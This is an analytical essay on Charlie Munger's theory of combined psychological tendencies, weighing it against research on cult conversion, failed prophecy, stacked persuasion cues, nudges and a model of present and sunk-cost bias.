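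He also says that some minds "simply snap" under cult pressure, and that one cult itself called conversion "snapping". Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman popularized the word with *Snapping*, their 1978 book about what they saw as an epidemic of sudden personality change. Barker's *Religious Movements* (1986), a review of sociologists' research, lists them among the writers who treat cult membership as something done to a helpless victim.

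Calling a conversion "snapping" doesn't explain how it happens or show that it was sudden. In 1975 the sociologist Robert Balch secretly joined a UFO cult for seven weeks, and he later interviewed 36 people who had left it. He came to question the popular view of conversion mostly because of what he saw members do in private. A recruit who is only playing the part of a convert may look to his parents as if he has snapped. Munger's theory can account for this, because he thought that people who pretend to hold a belief often come to hold it. But that process is gradual and doesn't require the extreme stress that Pavlov's dogs suffered when their cages flooded.

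### Counting everyone who came

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, got access to the Unification Church after a member asked whether she would like to study it. As Barker recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members from which she could choose interviewees at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also tracked more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential workshops in the London area in 1979, whether or not they joined.

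Ninety per cent didn't join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), in a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, gives the share who joined for more than a week as 10% and the share who were full-time members two years later as 4%. Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie* quotes a summary of her data that adds a figure of 5% after one year. (The same summary says that "fewer than 25%" joined for more than a week, which is looser but consistent.)

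| Stage | Per 1,000 workshop guests | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | – |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 10% |
| Full-time members after one year | 50 | 50% |
| Full-time members after two years | 40 | 80% |

Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, followed 104 potential converts at workshops in the United States around the same time. Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers, which would mean roughly ten of the 104 joined.

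The last column of the table shows that half the joiners had left full-time membership within a year, but only a fifth of those remaining left in the next. The departure rate could have fallen because members grew more committed, but it could also have fallen without anyone's commitment changing, because the people with the most doubts would leave first.

Most people dropped out even earlier, before the workshops where the brainwashing supposedly began. According to the summary that Wikipedia quotes, fewer than one in 200 of those who ever visited a centre were still in the movement two years later. If everyone who lasted that long had been through a workshop, and 4% of workshop guests lasted, then at most one visitor in eight can have gone on to a workshop.

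High turnover also explains an argument Barker had with FAIR, a British anti-cult group. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, FAIR's chairman protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because most people who joined didn't stay.

### Forty out of forty

Suppose an investigator interviews the 40 people in the table who were still members after two years, along with their parents. All 40 went to a workshop, met the smiling hosts and changed their lives soon afterwards. The workshop looks irresistible to him because he never meets the other 960 guests, who had the same weekend and aren't members. He has found that 100% of long-term converts attended a workshop, but he wanted to know what share of guests become long-term converts, which is 4%.

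Barker noted in 1986 that supporters of the brainwashing theory had rarely studied current members. They relied mainly on former ones, especially people who had been through "deprogramming", in which hired men kidnapped a convert and held him until he renounced his faith. Munger, who read and thought about cults, had even less direct knowledge of the 960.

The low conversion rate shows that the pressure could be resisted, but not that it was weak. If none of the hundred joiners would otherwise have sought out such a group, the workshops persuaded a tenth of their guests to change their lives radically, which would be a remarkable success. If most of the hundred were already looking for a religion, the workshops may have done little more than show them where to find one. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the guests with similar people who wanted to attend but were turned away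 at random.

Munger could fairly reply that he never said everyone would snap. He says that targets, like Pavlov's dogs, vary in susceptibility, and varying thresholds would produce figures like Barker's. But if conversion is the only sign of susceptibility, the claim fits a conversion rate of 1% as well as one of 99%. In Munger's telling, Pavlov could predict which dogs would break easily. For people, however, Barker reports that psychological tests have found little evidence that converts are abnormally weak compared with the general population. Some other kind of susceptibility may exist, such as being lonely when a friendly stranger approaches, but someone would have to measure it before the workshop.

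Barker's figures are harder to reconcile with the rest of the Pavlov analogy. If conversion were like the dogs' breakdowns, only renewed stress could undo it. Munger wondered whether the law should take that into account when parents wanted to deprogram their children. Most of the British joiners, however, left without being kidnapped for deprogramming. Barker later found that a large majority of the first members' children, who had grown up in the movement, had also left.

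Parents who mistakenly believed that conversion was irreversible paid deprogrammers up to tens of thousands of pounds or dollars to seize adult children who would probably have left their movement anyway. Many of these captives went back more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. In 1987 a court convicted a member of FAIR's committee of kidnapping and injuring a Scientologist he had tried to deprogram.

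However, the Church's methods may have been stronger elsewhere than in London. Its camp at Boonville in northern California was reputed to be far more systematic and effective, and many families who campaigned against cults had a child who had attended it. Barker's rates are good evidence about the workshops she studied but weaker evidence about Boonville.

### The brainwashing dispute

In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. Most drank poison, though some of the dead were babies and others were shot as they tried to escape. Many people could explain this only by mind control, and they extended the explanation to other new religions, although Jones's People's Temple differed from most of them in important ways. Two months later, Albert Gollin included an invented cult in a survey of residents of Washington,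 DC. One in ten respondents claimed to have heard of it, and more than a quarter disapproved of it.

Psychiatrists and psychologists tended to support the brainwashing theory, while sociologists tended to dismiss it. The American Psychological Association (APA) asked a task force under the psychologist Margaret Singer to investigate. *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986) covered religious cults, psychotherapy cults and commercial self-improvement courses. It excluded one-off swindles and concentrated on groups that used deceptive and indirect techniques systematically.

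In May 1987 the APA's board for social and ethical responsibility declined to accept the report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said it didn't have enough information to take a position on the brainwashing theory. Opponents of the theory have nonetheless often cited the rejection as the profession's verdict against it.

The critics' best argument is that the theory leaves out what recruits do for themselves. *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims* describes recruits as active agents who negotiate with a group and sometimes change it. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, points out that new movements threaten many established interests, including churches competing for the same young people and parents who had hoped their children would have conventional careers. That may explain why the accusation of brainwashing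 was popular, but parents with a motive to believe it could still be right.

Some scholars defend a narrower theory of brainwashing. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that cults use it less to recruit people than to keep them, by making it psychologically harder to leave until a committed core can hardly contemplate it. Barker's figures count against this for the typical joiner, who left, but they provide little evidence about the 40 in a thousand who stayed.

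An even more modest complaint is that recruiters lied. After talking to members from different parts of the United States, Galanter concluded that the Church had recruited about half its new members by deception during its peak years in the early 1970s. Eric's five days on the farm are an example. This complaint doesn't assume that recruiters overpowered anyone's will, so a low conversion rate doesn't refute it.

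Several studies found that people who left a movement by choice condemned it considerably less than people who had been deprogrammed. The deprogrammers may have taught their captives what to think. Their captives may also have been more deeply involved and had more to be angry about. Barker adds that most people's accounts of joining and leaving become more selective with time, which is a reason for caution with both fond and bitter memories.

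### After the flood that never came

Munger thought cults kept their converts partly through inconsistency-avoidance. For decades, the most famous evidence that commitment can survive disproof was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area. Martin said beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue believers by flying saucer.

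Neither the saucers nor the flood arrived. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. The psychologists reported that believers who had shunned publicity then sought it, and that their faith held. The case helped launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which describes the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs and what people do to relieve it.

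In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to challenge almost every part of this story. The group had been recruiting for months. In August, Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, sent a warning to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none had published it, but the magazine Roundhouse printed it in September. Three days before the expected flood, Riecken himself noted that press coverage had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

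The psychologists also judged similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery-plot salesman, which they treated as part of a period of little recruiting. But they used the hour and a half she spent explaining them to an air force sergeant on 18 December to illustrate her zeal.

Kelly's most damaging evidence concerns the night the saucers failed to appear. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". He mocked her first attempt to explain the saucers' absence, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied with a passionate speech about having given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts had vanished. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells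 Went Off*, a news report on Kelly's research, reports that the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership. In Munger's terms, they supplied authority and much of the social proof.

The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected spacemen to pick her up physically. She taught new followers for many years, but the 24 volumes of her teachings that they compiled contain no defense of the prophecy. In 1956 Festinger and his colleagues described only eight of the 33 people who attended the Michigan meetings as heavily committed, but a year later he wrote that Martin's group of 25 to 30 had believed completely.

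Kelly goes too far in calling every major claim in the book false. He accepts that believers held on for several days and took their new message to the press. Martin and the Laugheads also continued to believe in messages from space, and the historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs deepened. Laughead later suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds like an attempt to save part of the belief rather than abandon it. Kelly argues that only faith in the specific prophecy should count, since Festinger and his colleagues applied that standard to other sects. That is a fair test of their book, but Munger's inconsistency-avoidance could just as well lead someone to drop one prediction to keep the rest of a world view.

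Later researchers mostly failed to find the same pattern elsewhere. Studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions did not lead to a burst of recruiting and sometimes did the group lasting damage. Other scholars still concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures, but Kelly thinks they were looking mainly at survivors. One influential review cited five groups as examples of survival. Two had collapsed at once, a third had lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to a fourth. Sociologists can't observe a group that has already dissolved, just as studies of converts leave out the guests who went home without joining.

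## Selling with several kinds of influence at once

A seller can test the effect of one influence by removing it, which is hard to do with a cult weekend. He can run an advertisement with and without an expert's recommendation and count the customers each time. Researchers have run many such tests, some of them using the influences Munger had in mind.

### Plastic bowls and sugared water

In the Harvard talk, Munger gave the Tupperware party as an example of combined tendencies. A woman invites friends to her home, where they watch a demonstration of plastic food containers and order some. Munger said Tupperware had made billions of dollars from a few manipulative tricks. Justin Dart forced the business on the directors of the company he ran, and some found it so tacky that they resigned. Munger said Dart's decision had been right, at least financially.

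Cialdini analyses the Tupperware party in *Influence*. Before the buying starts, the guests play games for prizes, and those who win nothing pick a present from a bag, so every guest feels she owes something back. Each guest tells the others how she uses the Tupperware she already has, which commits her in public to liking it. Once the orders begin, each one is social proof for the next guest. Cialdini thinks the guests' liking for the hostess matters most. She is their friend and gets a share of the takings, so it is hard to refuse the saleswoman without refusing the hostess too.

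At Harvard, Munger claimed that such a combination has much more power to change behaviour than one tendency acting alone. This is a fairly modest claim. Suppose free gifts alone sell ten extra bowls at a party, friendship alone sells six, and the two together sell 13. The combination sells more than either influence alone, but less than their sum of 16.

His other example of selling is a thought exercise from a July 1996 talk, "Practical Thought about Practical Thought?". It is 1884, and a rich man in Atlanta called Glotz will put $2 million into a new soft-drink company, which must be named Coca-Cola. The listener has to explain how it could be worth $2 trillion by 2034. Munger first calculates that if eight billion people each drink eight small servings of liquid a day, and Coca-Cola gets an eighth of that, it will sell 2.92 trillion servings a year. At four cents' profit per serving,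 it will earn $117 billion a year.

Then he asks what would get people to drink so much of it. Sugar, caffeine, flavour and cold reward the drinker at every swallow. Advertising ties the drink to things people already like. Seeing others drink it provides social proof, so it should be on sale everywhere. Munger compares the result to an autocatalytic reaction, a chemical reaction sped up by its own product, and calls it a lollapalooza effect. He also inverts the problem and lists what could ruin the company, such as letting a rival use half its name or suddenly changing the flavour. He had the benefit of hindsight for these two warnings, since he knew about Pepsi-Cola and about the angry customers who greeted New Coke in 1985.

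In the same talk, Munger mentions tuberculosis, which doctors brought under control only by giving each patient three drugs together. A bacterium that resists one of the drugs will rarely resist the other two as well, and a few survivors can bring the disease back, so a cure may need all three. The comparison with selling is imperfect, because a shop makes money from each customer it wins over, even if the others don't buy.

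Munger didn't think combining several influences was bad in itself. He says in the Stripe Press text that persuasive power "can be used for good or ill", and he defends Captain Cook's sauerkraut trick as ethical and wise. At Harvard he praised Alcoholics Anonymous for using four or five tendencies at once to help people stop drinking.

### Buying from a friend

Frenzen and Davis (1990), in *Purchasing Behavior in Embedded Markets*, studied home parties as a market in which buyers both get a product and maintain a friendship. The strength of a guest's tie to the seller and how indebted she felt to the seller significantly affected how likely she was to buy. Cialdini reports the result more strikingly, writing that the social tie was twice as likely as liking for the product to determine a purchase.

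The meaning of "twice as likely to determine" is unclear. A factor's weight in such a study depends on how much that factor varies. If the guests range from sisters to near-strangers while the bowls are all similar, friendship will seem to decide nearly everything.

The study still supports Munger's view that liking and reciprocation sell bowls, but it doesn't show that they multiply each other's effect. They may not be separate influences, because close friends tend to owe each other favours.

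### An expert, some students and a plane crash

Kaptein and Duplinsky (2013), in *Combining multiple influence strategies to increase consumer compliance*, tested authority and social proof together. Forty-four students imagined that they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada in January, and ranked 12 salvaged items by their importance for survival. A website then gave everyone the same six suggestions for improving the ranking, but attributed them to a survival expert, to other students who had done well at such problems, or to both.

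Some students with two sources read that the sources agreed on five of the six suggestions, and others read that the sources disagreed on five. The score measured how far each student moved the items in the suggested direction.

In a pre-test for this first study, 144 of 145 students preferred the expert's advice. For a second study, with 48 new students, Kaptein and Duplinsky replaced the expert with a doctor. People in a pre-test liked the doctor about as much as they liked the student group.

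| Average compliance score | Expert or doctor alone | Students alone | Both, mostly agreeing | Both, mostly disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study (survival expert) | 23.6 | 9.3 | about 17 | about 17 |
| Second study (doctor) | 19.5 | 18.5 | 21.1 | 12.3 |

In the first study, adding the students' endorsement to the expert's made people comply less than they did with the expert's alone. In the second, two agreeing sources did slightly better than either one alone, but with 12 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. Kaptein and Duplinsky conclude that combining strategies doesn't help and may do harm.

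The studies undermine the idea that a second influence always helps, but they can't show whether the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, because nobody received the suggestions without a source. If unattributed suggestions would have scored 17 in the second study, the doctor added 2.5 points and the students added 1.5. Adding both effects to 17 gives 21, almost exactly the actual score for the two together. If unattributed suggestions would have scored 10, the same calculation gives 28, well above the actual score.

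Kaptein and Duplinsky then ran six Google advertisements inviting people to take part in a study. Three used one influence each, with the message that hundreds of others had taken part, that a Professor Ford recommended the study, or that only 18 hours were left. People clicked on these in 0.47%, 0.25% and 0.36% of views. The other three contained all three messages in different orders, and got 0.22%, 0.24% and 0.14%. Overall, people clicked on the single messages about twice as often as the combinations.

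There was no plain advertisement either, but for the three effects to add up to the combined result, a plain one would have needed clicks on about 0.44% of views. That would mean the professor and the deadline each reduced clicks. It seems more likely that the combination did worse than the sum of the three effects.

Something went wrong with the rotation of the advertisements, since one of the combined versions got 64,810 views and the other two got fewer than 24,000 each. Different kinds of people may therefore have seen different versions. But the rate for the combined versions is still only 0.23% without the one that got the most views. The combined messages also had to fit three points into a very short text, so some people may have found them harder to read.

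Other real-life evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Kaptein and Duplinsky describe work by Falbe and Yukl, who asked people about attempts to influence them and found that combinations of tactics worked better than single ones. Most of those attempts were first tries, though, which may have made the single tactics look weak. In a controlled experiment in 1992, Barry and Shapiro repeatedly got less compliance from combinations.

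### When another reason makes things worse

One reason stacking may fail is that people notice it. Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson showed consumers one to six positive claims about, for example, a shampoo, a breakfast cereal or a politician, according to the marketing consultant Prus (2014). When people knew the source wanted to persuade them, their impressions improved up to three claims and then got worse, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014). Carlson, quoted in CBIA's *In Marketing Three’s a Charm*, says this happens because people who realise they are being persuaded become sceptical of all the claims, including the ones that had worked.

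So the fourth claim's effect depends on the first three, and the joint effect is smaller than the sum. But the four claims about a shampoo are arguments of the same kind, not four of Munger's tendencies. The experiment is relevant to his theory mainly because the claims arouse suspicion.

Influence at Work, Cialdini's consulting firm, describes an experiment in which requests to donate to charity included two selfish reasons, two unselfish reasons or all four. People who saw all four were much less willing to donate, and surveys afterwards suggested that they had recognised an attempt to influence them. Similarly, Kaptein, Duplinsky and Markopoulos (2011), in *Means based adaptive persuasive systems*, found that telling people about an intent to persuade them can reduce compliance.

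Munger knew that people sometimes go along with manipulation they have noticed. A beautiful dinner companion once asked him what one word accounted for his remarkable success. He recognised a practised routine, loved it anyway, and told her he was rational. Guests at a Tupperware party also know that someone wants to sell them bowls. Suspicion probably prevents more sales when the seller is a stranger who is easy to ignore.

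Stacking can also fail when people aren't suspicious, because they average reasons instead of adding them. *“Top 10” reasons* (2016) found that a message worked better with only highly persuasive reasons than with mildly favourable ones added. The first plane-crash study fits this rather well. The expert and the students together scored about 17, close to the midpoint of about 16.5 between the expert's 23.6 and the students' 9.3.

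The peak at three does not always appear, however. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced it only among consumers who were not forming mental images. In an older experiment that the Rotman School of Management describes, people imagining themselves as jurors read one, four or seven arguments from each side, and the more arguments a side gave, the more they leaned its way. Jurors know that both lawyers are trying to persuade them, but unlike someone looking at shampoo, they have a duty to weigh what they hear.

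### Nudges in pairs

Governments and companies have a strong practical interest in combining nudges, which change how people see a choice without changing their options or the prices. The best single experiment on such combinations included an untreated group, which Kaptein and Duplinsky lacked. Alec Brandon and colleagues (2019) worked with the energy company Opower and randomly assigned 42,100 households in southern California to receive no messages, one of two reports or both. One report was designed to cut electricity use at times of peak demand, and the other to cut it overall. Both appealed to social instincts such as the desire to conform.

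During peak events in the summer of 2014, the first report alone cut consumption by 3.8% and the second alone by 2.1%, according to Robert Metcalfe, one of the researchers. Together they cut it by 6.8%, which is 0.9 percentage points more than the sum of the separate effects. The researchers couldn't distinguish that difference from chance, so the effects appear to have been additive. Metcalfe estimates that prices would have to rise by nearly 70% to match the joint effect, so it was quite large even if the reports didn't strengthen each other's effects.

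*Synergies of interventions to promote pro-environmental behaviors* (2024) is a meta-analysis of nudges, lessons, taxes and subsidies, alone and in combination. On average, the combinations achieved less than the sum of their parts. According to *Policy mixes more likely to succeed in fostering sustainable, climate-friendly behaviour*, a European Commission news item reposted by EOC, the evidence covers 57 effect sizes from 37 studies, and the combinations still beat the most effective single measure they contained. The 13 bowls showed the same pattern, which fits what Munger claimed at Harvard much better than the explosive version of his theory.

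Overlap between the influences is a likely cause. A shopper who has read that a product is a best-seller already thinks it is probably good, so an expert's recommendation tells her less than it would alone. Influences that work in different ways should overlap less. Combinations of nudges with money did particularly well in the meta-analysis, which fits with Munger putting incentives at the top of his list. Behaviour also slipped back faster after a combination ended than after a single measure did, so combinations could look less effective in a later comparison.

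Evidence from other reviews can easily mislead. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pools studies that prompted clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from treatment. Nudges combined with other components multiplied the odds of success by about 4, and nudges alone by about 1.9. But these were different studies in different places, and hospitals that add several components may also try harder. *Norms, prices, and commitment*, a review of energy experiments, warns that when researchers combine measures without proper control groups, they can't identify which one worked.

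Manhardt and Duane (2026), in *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games*, found two nudges that worked against each other. They had 181 young adults open up to ten boxes, each containing a sum of money. Participants could accept a box or move on, but could not return to a box they had passed. The experiment tested every combination of three nudges, including a counter of boxes opened and a message about what others did.

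By their estimates, the counter alone raised the accepted amount by about $4 and the social message alone made almost no difference. Together they lowered it by nearly $5, which is much worse than the sum of their separate effects. Accepted amounts in the game ranged from $160 to $201.

The evidence is thin. Each group had about 23 people, and the interaction was statistically significant on one measure but not on another. Adding the third nudge also seemed to undo some of the harm. The study measured how well people chose, rather than whether they did what someone wanted. Manhardt and Duane expected the counter to make people stop sooner, but it made them open more boxes. If the nudges were pulling people in different directions, this wasn't a confluence in Munger's sense.

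### No room left to move

If a seller's expert has already won over 95% of customers, adding social proof will increase sales very little, because few customers are left to persuade. The seller may wrongly conclude that social proof is weak or that the two influences interfere with each other.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found a way round this in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, though they tested language models rather than people. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to recommend one of two closely matched pairs of headphones. When one pair carried a strong best-seller claim, the model picked it all 144 times. The researchers then raised the price of that pair until the model chose it only half the time, which took a premium of about 13%. For an expert recommendation, the equivalent premium was about 20%.

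To test combinations, they used weaker versions of social proof, authority and scarcity, so that adding another influence could still change the choices. They tried all eight combinations, and kept the descriptions the same length by putting a neutral sentence wherever an influence was missing. The results were consistent with the effects adding together, on both the log-odds and the price scales. With six product pairs and one model, they could have missed a moderate interaction.

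Scarcity also had little effect on the model, worth only 1.6%, so it would be rash to assume that people combine influences in the same way. But the method would work for people. A shop could raise the price of a bowl until the guests stop buying, both with and without the free gift, to learn what the hostess's friendship is worth in each case.

### The living room and the copying machine

Munger would probably reply that most of these tests have little to do with his cases. Someone can read a line in an advertisement in a second and ignore it without consequence. A guest at a Tupperware party spends an evening in a friend's living room, receives a present, and has to decide whether to order in front of everyone. If people give way only when pressure passes a threshold, a few mild messages might not reach it.

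That objection is fair to raise against the Google advertisements and the imaginary plane crash, but it is weaker against the electricity experiment, which measured households' actual use. It also doesn't fit the Coca-Cola exercise, because advertisements and the sight of other people drinking are mild pressures too. Munger thought these pressures grew powerful through repetition and because each drinker encourages the next.

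That last point gives him a better reply. Most of these experiments measured how people responded on their own, so they leave out any effect of one person's purchase on the next person's. At a party, the first order may prompt the second, and a gift that persuades one hesitant guest may lead five to buy bowls. A small interaction between influences on each guest might therefore produce a large one in total sales. To test this, a company could run a factorial experiment on gifts and ordering aloud, but it would have to randomise whole parties instead of individual guests and compare their total sales.

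Munger himself didn't always think that influence required strong pressure. As evidence for his reason-respecting tendency, he used an experiment in which people got to the front of the queue for a copying machine by explaining, "I have to make some copies." Everyone in the queue had to make copies, so the reason was empty. He concluded that even meaningless reasons increase compliance.

Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published that experiment in 1978. An experimenter approached people who were about to use a copier and asked to copy either five or 20 pages first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard the empty reason, and some heard that the experimenter was in a rush. The researchers counted a favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person she was interrupting, and as large if she had more.

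| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Munger reports only the first row. The famous effect of the empty reason was that five more people out of 15 agreed, and it disappeared when the favour was large. The real reason may have helped with large favours, though the groups are too small to be sure. With small favours, it could hardly have done better than the empty one, because nearly everyone given the empty reason agreed.

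Langer and colleagues thought that people handle a trivial request without much thought and start paying attention when it has consequences for them. If they are right, Munger can't assume that an influence which works on small favours will work better when the consequences are larger. A guest who would let a stranger copy five pages for no good reason may still want a good reason before buying another set of bowls.

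## Putting more money into a failing project

The owner of a failing business can ruin himself without pressure from anyone else. In the Stripe Press text, Munger describes a man who gradually uses up all his good assets trying to rescue a big venture that is going bad. He thinks inconsistency-avoidance and deprival-superreaction often combine to cause this kind of ruin. Elsewhere in the talk he adds a third influence, contrast-misreaction, which lets people end up in disaster through a series of small steps. He says one of the best antidotes is "good poker skill learned young".

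All three tendencies push the owner the same way, but Munger also knew that tendencies can oppose each other. He traced guilt to a conflict between reciprocation and the urge to take all of a good thing, and he thought treatments for addiction work by setting some tendencies against others. So a person with two biases might do better or worse than a person with one.

### A planner with two biases

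*Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) presents a mathematical model of one such pair, present bias and sunk-cost bias. Present bias is the tendency to give present costs and benefits too much weight compared with later ones. It is why people buy gym memberships and then stay at home. Sunk-cost bias is the tendency to let unrecoverable costs influence later decisions. Someone has it if he would drive through a snowstorm to a concert because he paid for the ticket, but would stay at home if the ticket had been a gift.

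The model represents a project as a graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. Each point is a stage of the project, such as having joined the gym, and each arrow is a step with a cost. The planner starts at one point and collects a reward, R, if she reaches the last. At any point she can follow one of the outgoing arrows or give up. If she gives up, she gets no reward and doesn't recover what she has spent.

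Present bias multiplies the cost of the next step by a number b, which is at least 1:

perceived cost = b × (cost of the next step) + (cost of all later steps)

Sunk-cost bias makes giving up hurt by λ times the amount already spent, where λ is zero or more. That is equivalent to adding the same amount to the reward for finishing, so the planner carries on as long as

perceived cost ≤ R + λ × (amount already spent)

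It also matters whether planners know about their biases. Unaware planners expect to behave perfectly sensibly from the next step onwards, while aware planners correctly predict their own later behaviour.

The model represents sunk-cost bias with a single number, so it doesn't separate Munger's two tendencies, either of which could produce that bias. Present bias has no close counterpart on his list. The model therefore doesn't test his explanation of ruin, but it shows exactly how two biases can interact in one decision.

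### A venture and a gym

The first example simplifies a graph that Kleinberg and colleagues use in a proof. An owner will collect $200,000 if he finishes a venture. He can finish it now for $100,000, or pay less to keep it going for a year and finish it later at a higher cost. His b is 2, his λ is 1, and he is unaware of both biases. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| Year | Already spent | How big the reward feels | Finishing now | Waiting a year, then finishing |
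|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 100, feels like 200 | 39 + 120, feels like 198 |
| 2 | 39 | 239 | 120, feels like 240 | 47 + 144, feels like 238 |
| 3 | 86 | 286 | 144, feels like 288 | 57 + 171, feels like 285 |
| 4 | 143 | 343 | 171, feels like 342 | 68 + 205, feels like 341 |

Every year he decides to wait, intending to finish the next year. By the start of the fifth year he has spent $211,000, more than the venture could pay him. Present bias makes him put off the big payment. With that bias alone, he would quit in the second year with a loss of only $39,000, because both options would then feel more expensive than a $200,000 reward. He stays because sunk-cost bias keeps inflating the reward.

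In the second example, which is from the paper, a woman wants to take a yoga class that requires 10 units of effort and is worth 19 to her. A basic gym membership costs 1 now and 2 more on the day of the class. A deluxe membership costs 4 now and nothing later. Her b is 2, her λ is ½, and she is aware of both biases.

The basic membership is the cheapest plan, with a total cost of 13. But she knows that on the day, the effort and fee would feel like a cost of 24 and the reward would feel like 19.5, so she wouldn't go. With the deluxe membership, going to the class would feel like a cost of 20, and the 4 she had already spent would make the reward feel like 21. She buys the deluxe membership, goes to the class and comes out 5 ahead. If she had only present bias, she would realise that neither membership would get her to the class, so she wouldn't join.

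| Biases | Unaware owner's gain or loss | Aware gym member's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +$100,000 | +6 |
| Sunk-cost bias only | +$100,000 | +6 |
| Present bias only | −$39,000 | 0 |
| Both | −$211,000 by year 5, and growing | +5 |

Present bias alone costs the owner $139,000 compared with having no bias, and sunk-cost bias alone costs him nothing. Together they cost him at least $311,000, more than the sum of their separate costs. For the gym member, however, sunk-cost bias offsets most of the harm from present bias.

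In this model, sunk-cost bias does no harm on its own because planners know every cost in advance. A planner without present bias would never start a project that wasn't worth finishing, and so would never need to abandon one. Real ventures go bad unexpectedly. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (2021) adds this kind of uncertainty by making the result of each step partly random, and examines how much worse off sunk-cost bias then makes a planner.

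### What awareness is worth

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that an aware planner with both biases always finishes what she starts, and that her gain falls short of the best possible by at most (b − 1) times the cost of the lowest-cost route. For the gym member, that limit was 13 and the actual shortfall was 1. Sunk-cost bias doesn't raise this limit, however strong it is. The same researchers' *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) had already shown that aware planners with present bias alone incur at most b times the lowest possible cost.

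Within that limit, adding sunk-cost bias can help or hurt. Suppose a student has four weeks to do three projects. Doing one project in a week takes 4 units of effort, doing two takes 10, and passing the class is worth 17.5 units to her. Her b is 2. If she has only present bias and knows it, she does one project in each of the last three weeks, because she knows she would drop out rather than do two in the final week. Her net gain is 5.5 units.

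If she also has sunk-cost bias, with λ at ¾, she knows that after doing one project she will put off the other two until the last week and then force herself through them. Starting the first project therefore feels like 2 × 4 + 10 = 18, which is more than 17.5, so she never enrols. Without this bias, her readiness to quit was useful because it stopped her from procrastinating.

Unaware planners have no comparable limit. Their costs can grow exponentially with n, the number of points in the graph, up to roughly R × (1 + λ/b)ⁿ. With present bias alone, they never lose more than the reward. But sunk-cost bias can also help an unaware planner by getting her through an unpleasant last step of a project worth finishing. Compared with present bias alone, it can raise her gain by up to R × (1 − 1/b), which is half the reward when b is 2.

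Knowing about only one of the biases gives little protection. Planners who know about their present bias but not their sunk-cost bias can still run up exponential costs, because the money they have already spent alters what they want and they keep changing their plans. Planners who know only about their sunk-cost bias behave exactly like those who know about neither. This supports Munger's advice to go through the whole checklist instead of stopping at the first tendency that fits.

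The model gives weaker support to Munger's hope that people who understand a tendency can resist it. Aware planners in the model still have their biases but plan around them. They also know the exact size of each bias, which no real person does. Even then, finding the right plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The planner's choice at each point depends on how much she has spent by then, so she has to consider many possible versions of her later self.

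### Testing the owner's two motives

Some people plan around sunk costs, both their own and other people's. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a nuclear-industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. He thought nobody would stop the industry once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground.

In their best-known question, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Most students said they would spend the last 10% of the budget anyway. When nothing had yet been spent and an employee suggested using $1 million to build such a plane, most refused. Other students answered the same two questions about a company they had no connection to.

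| Share who would spend the money | Nothing spent yet | Project 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's company | 5% (2 of 37) | 64% (37 of 58) |
| "You" are the president | 17% (10 of 60) | 85% (41 of 48) |

Arkes and Blumer compared these groups in pairs, but together the four groups form a factorial experiment on something close to Munger's two causes. Money already spent should trigger the fear of loss, and being the president should trigger the wish to stay consistent. Adding the two effects in percentage points predicts that 75% would continue under both pressures, while adding them in log-odds predicts 86%. The actual figure was 85%. The 10-point excess over the first prediction has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so even on the percentage scale there is only weak evidence that the two pressures strengthen each other. The four groups also came from two separate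 experiments.

It is also uncertain whether the money already spent was what made people continue. *The psychology of project termination* reports an argument by Conlon and Garland (1993) that researchers had confused sunk cost with nearness to completion. A project that has used 90% of its budget is usually almost finished, and people may continue because they like finishing things.

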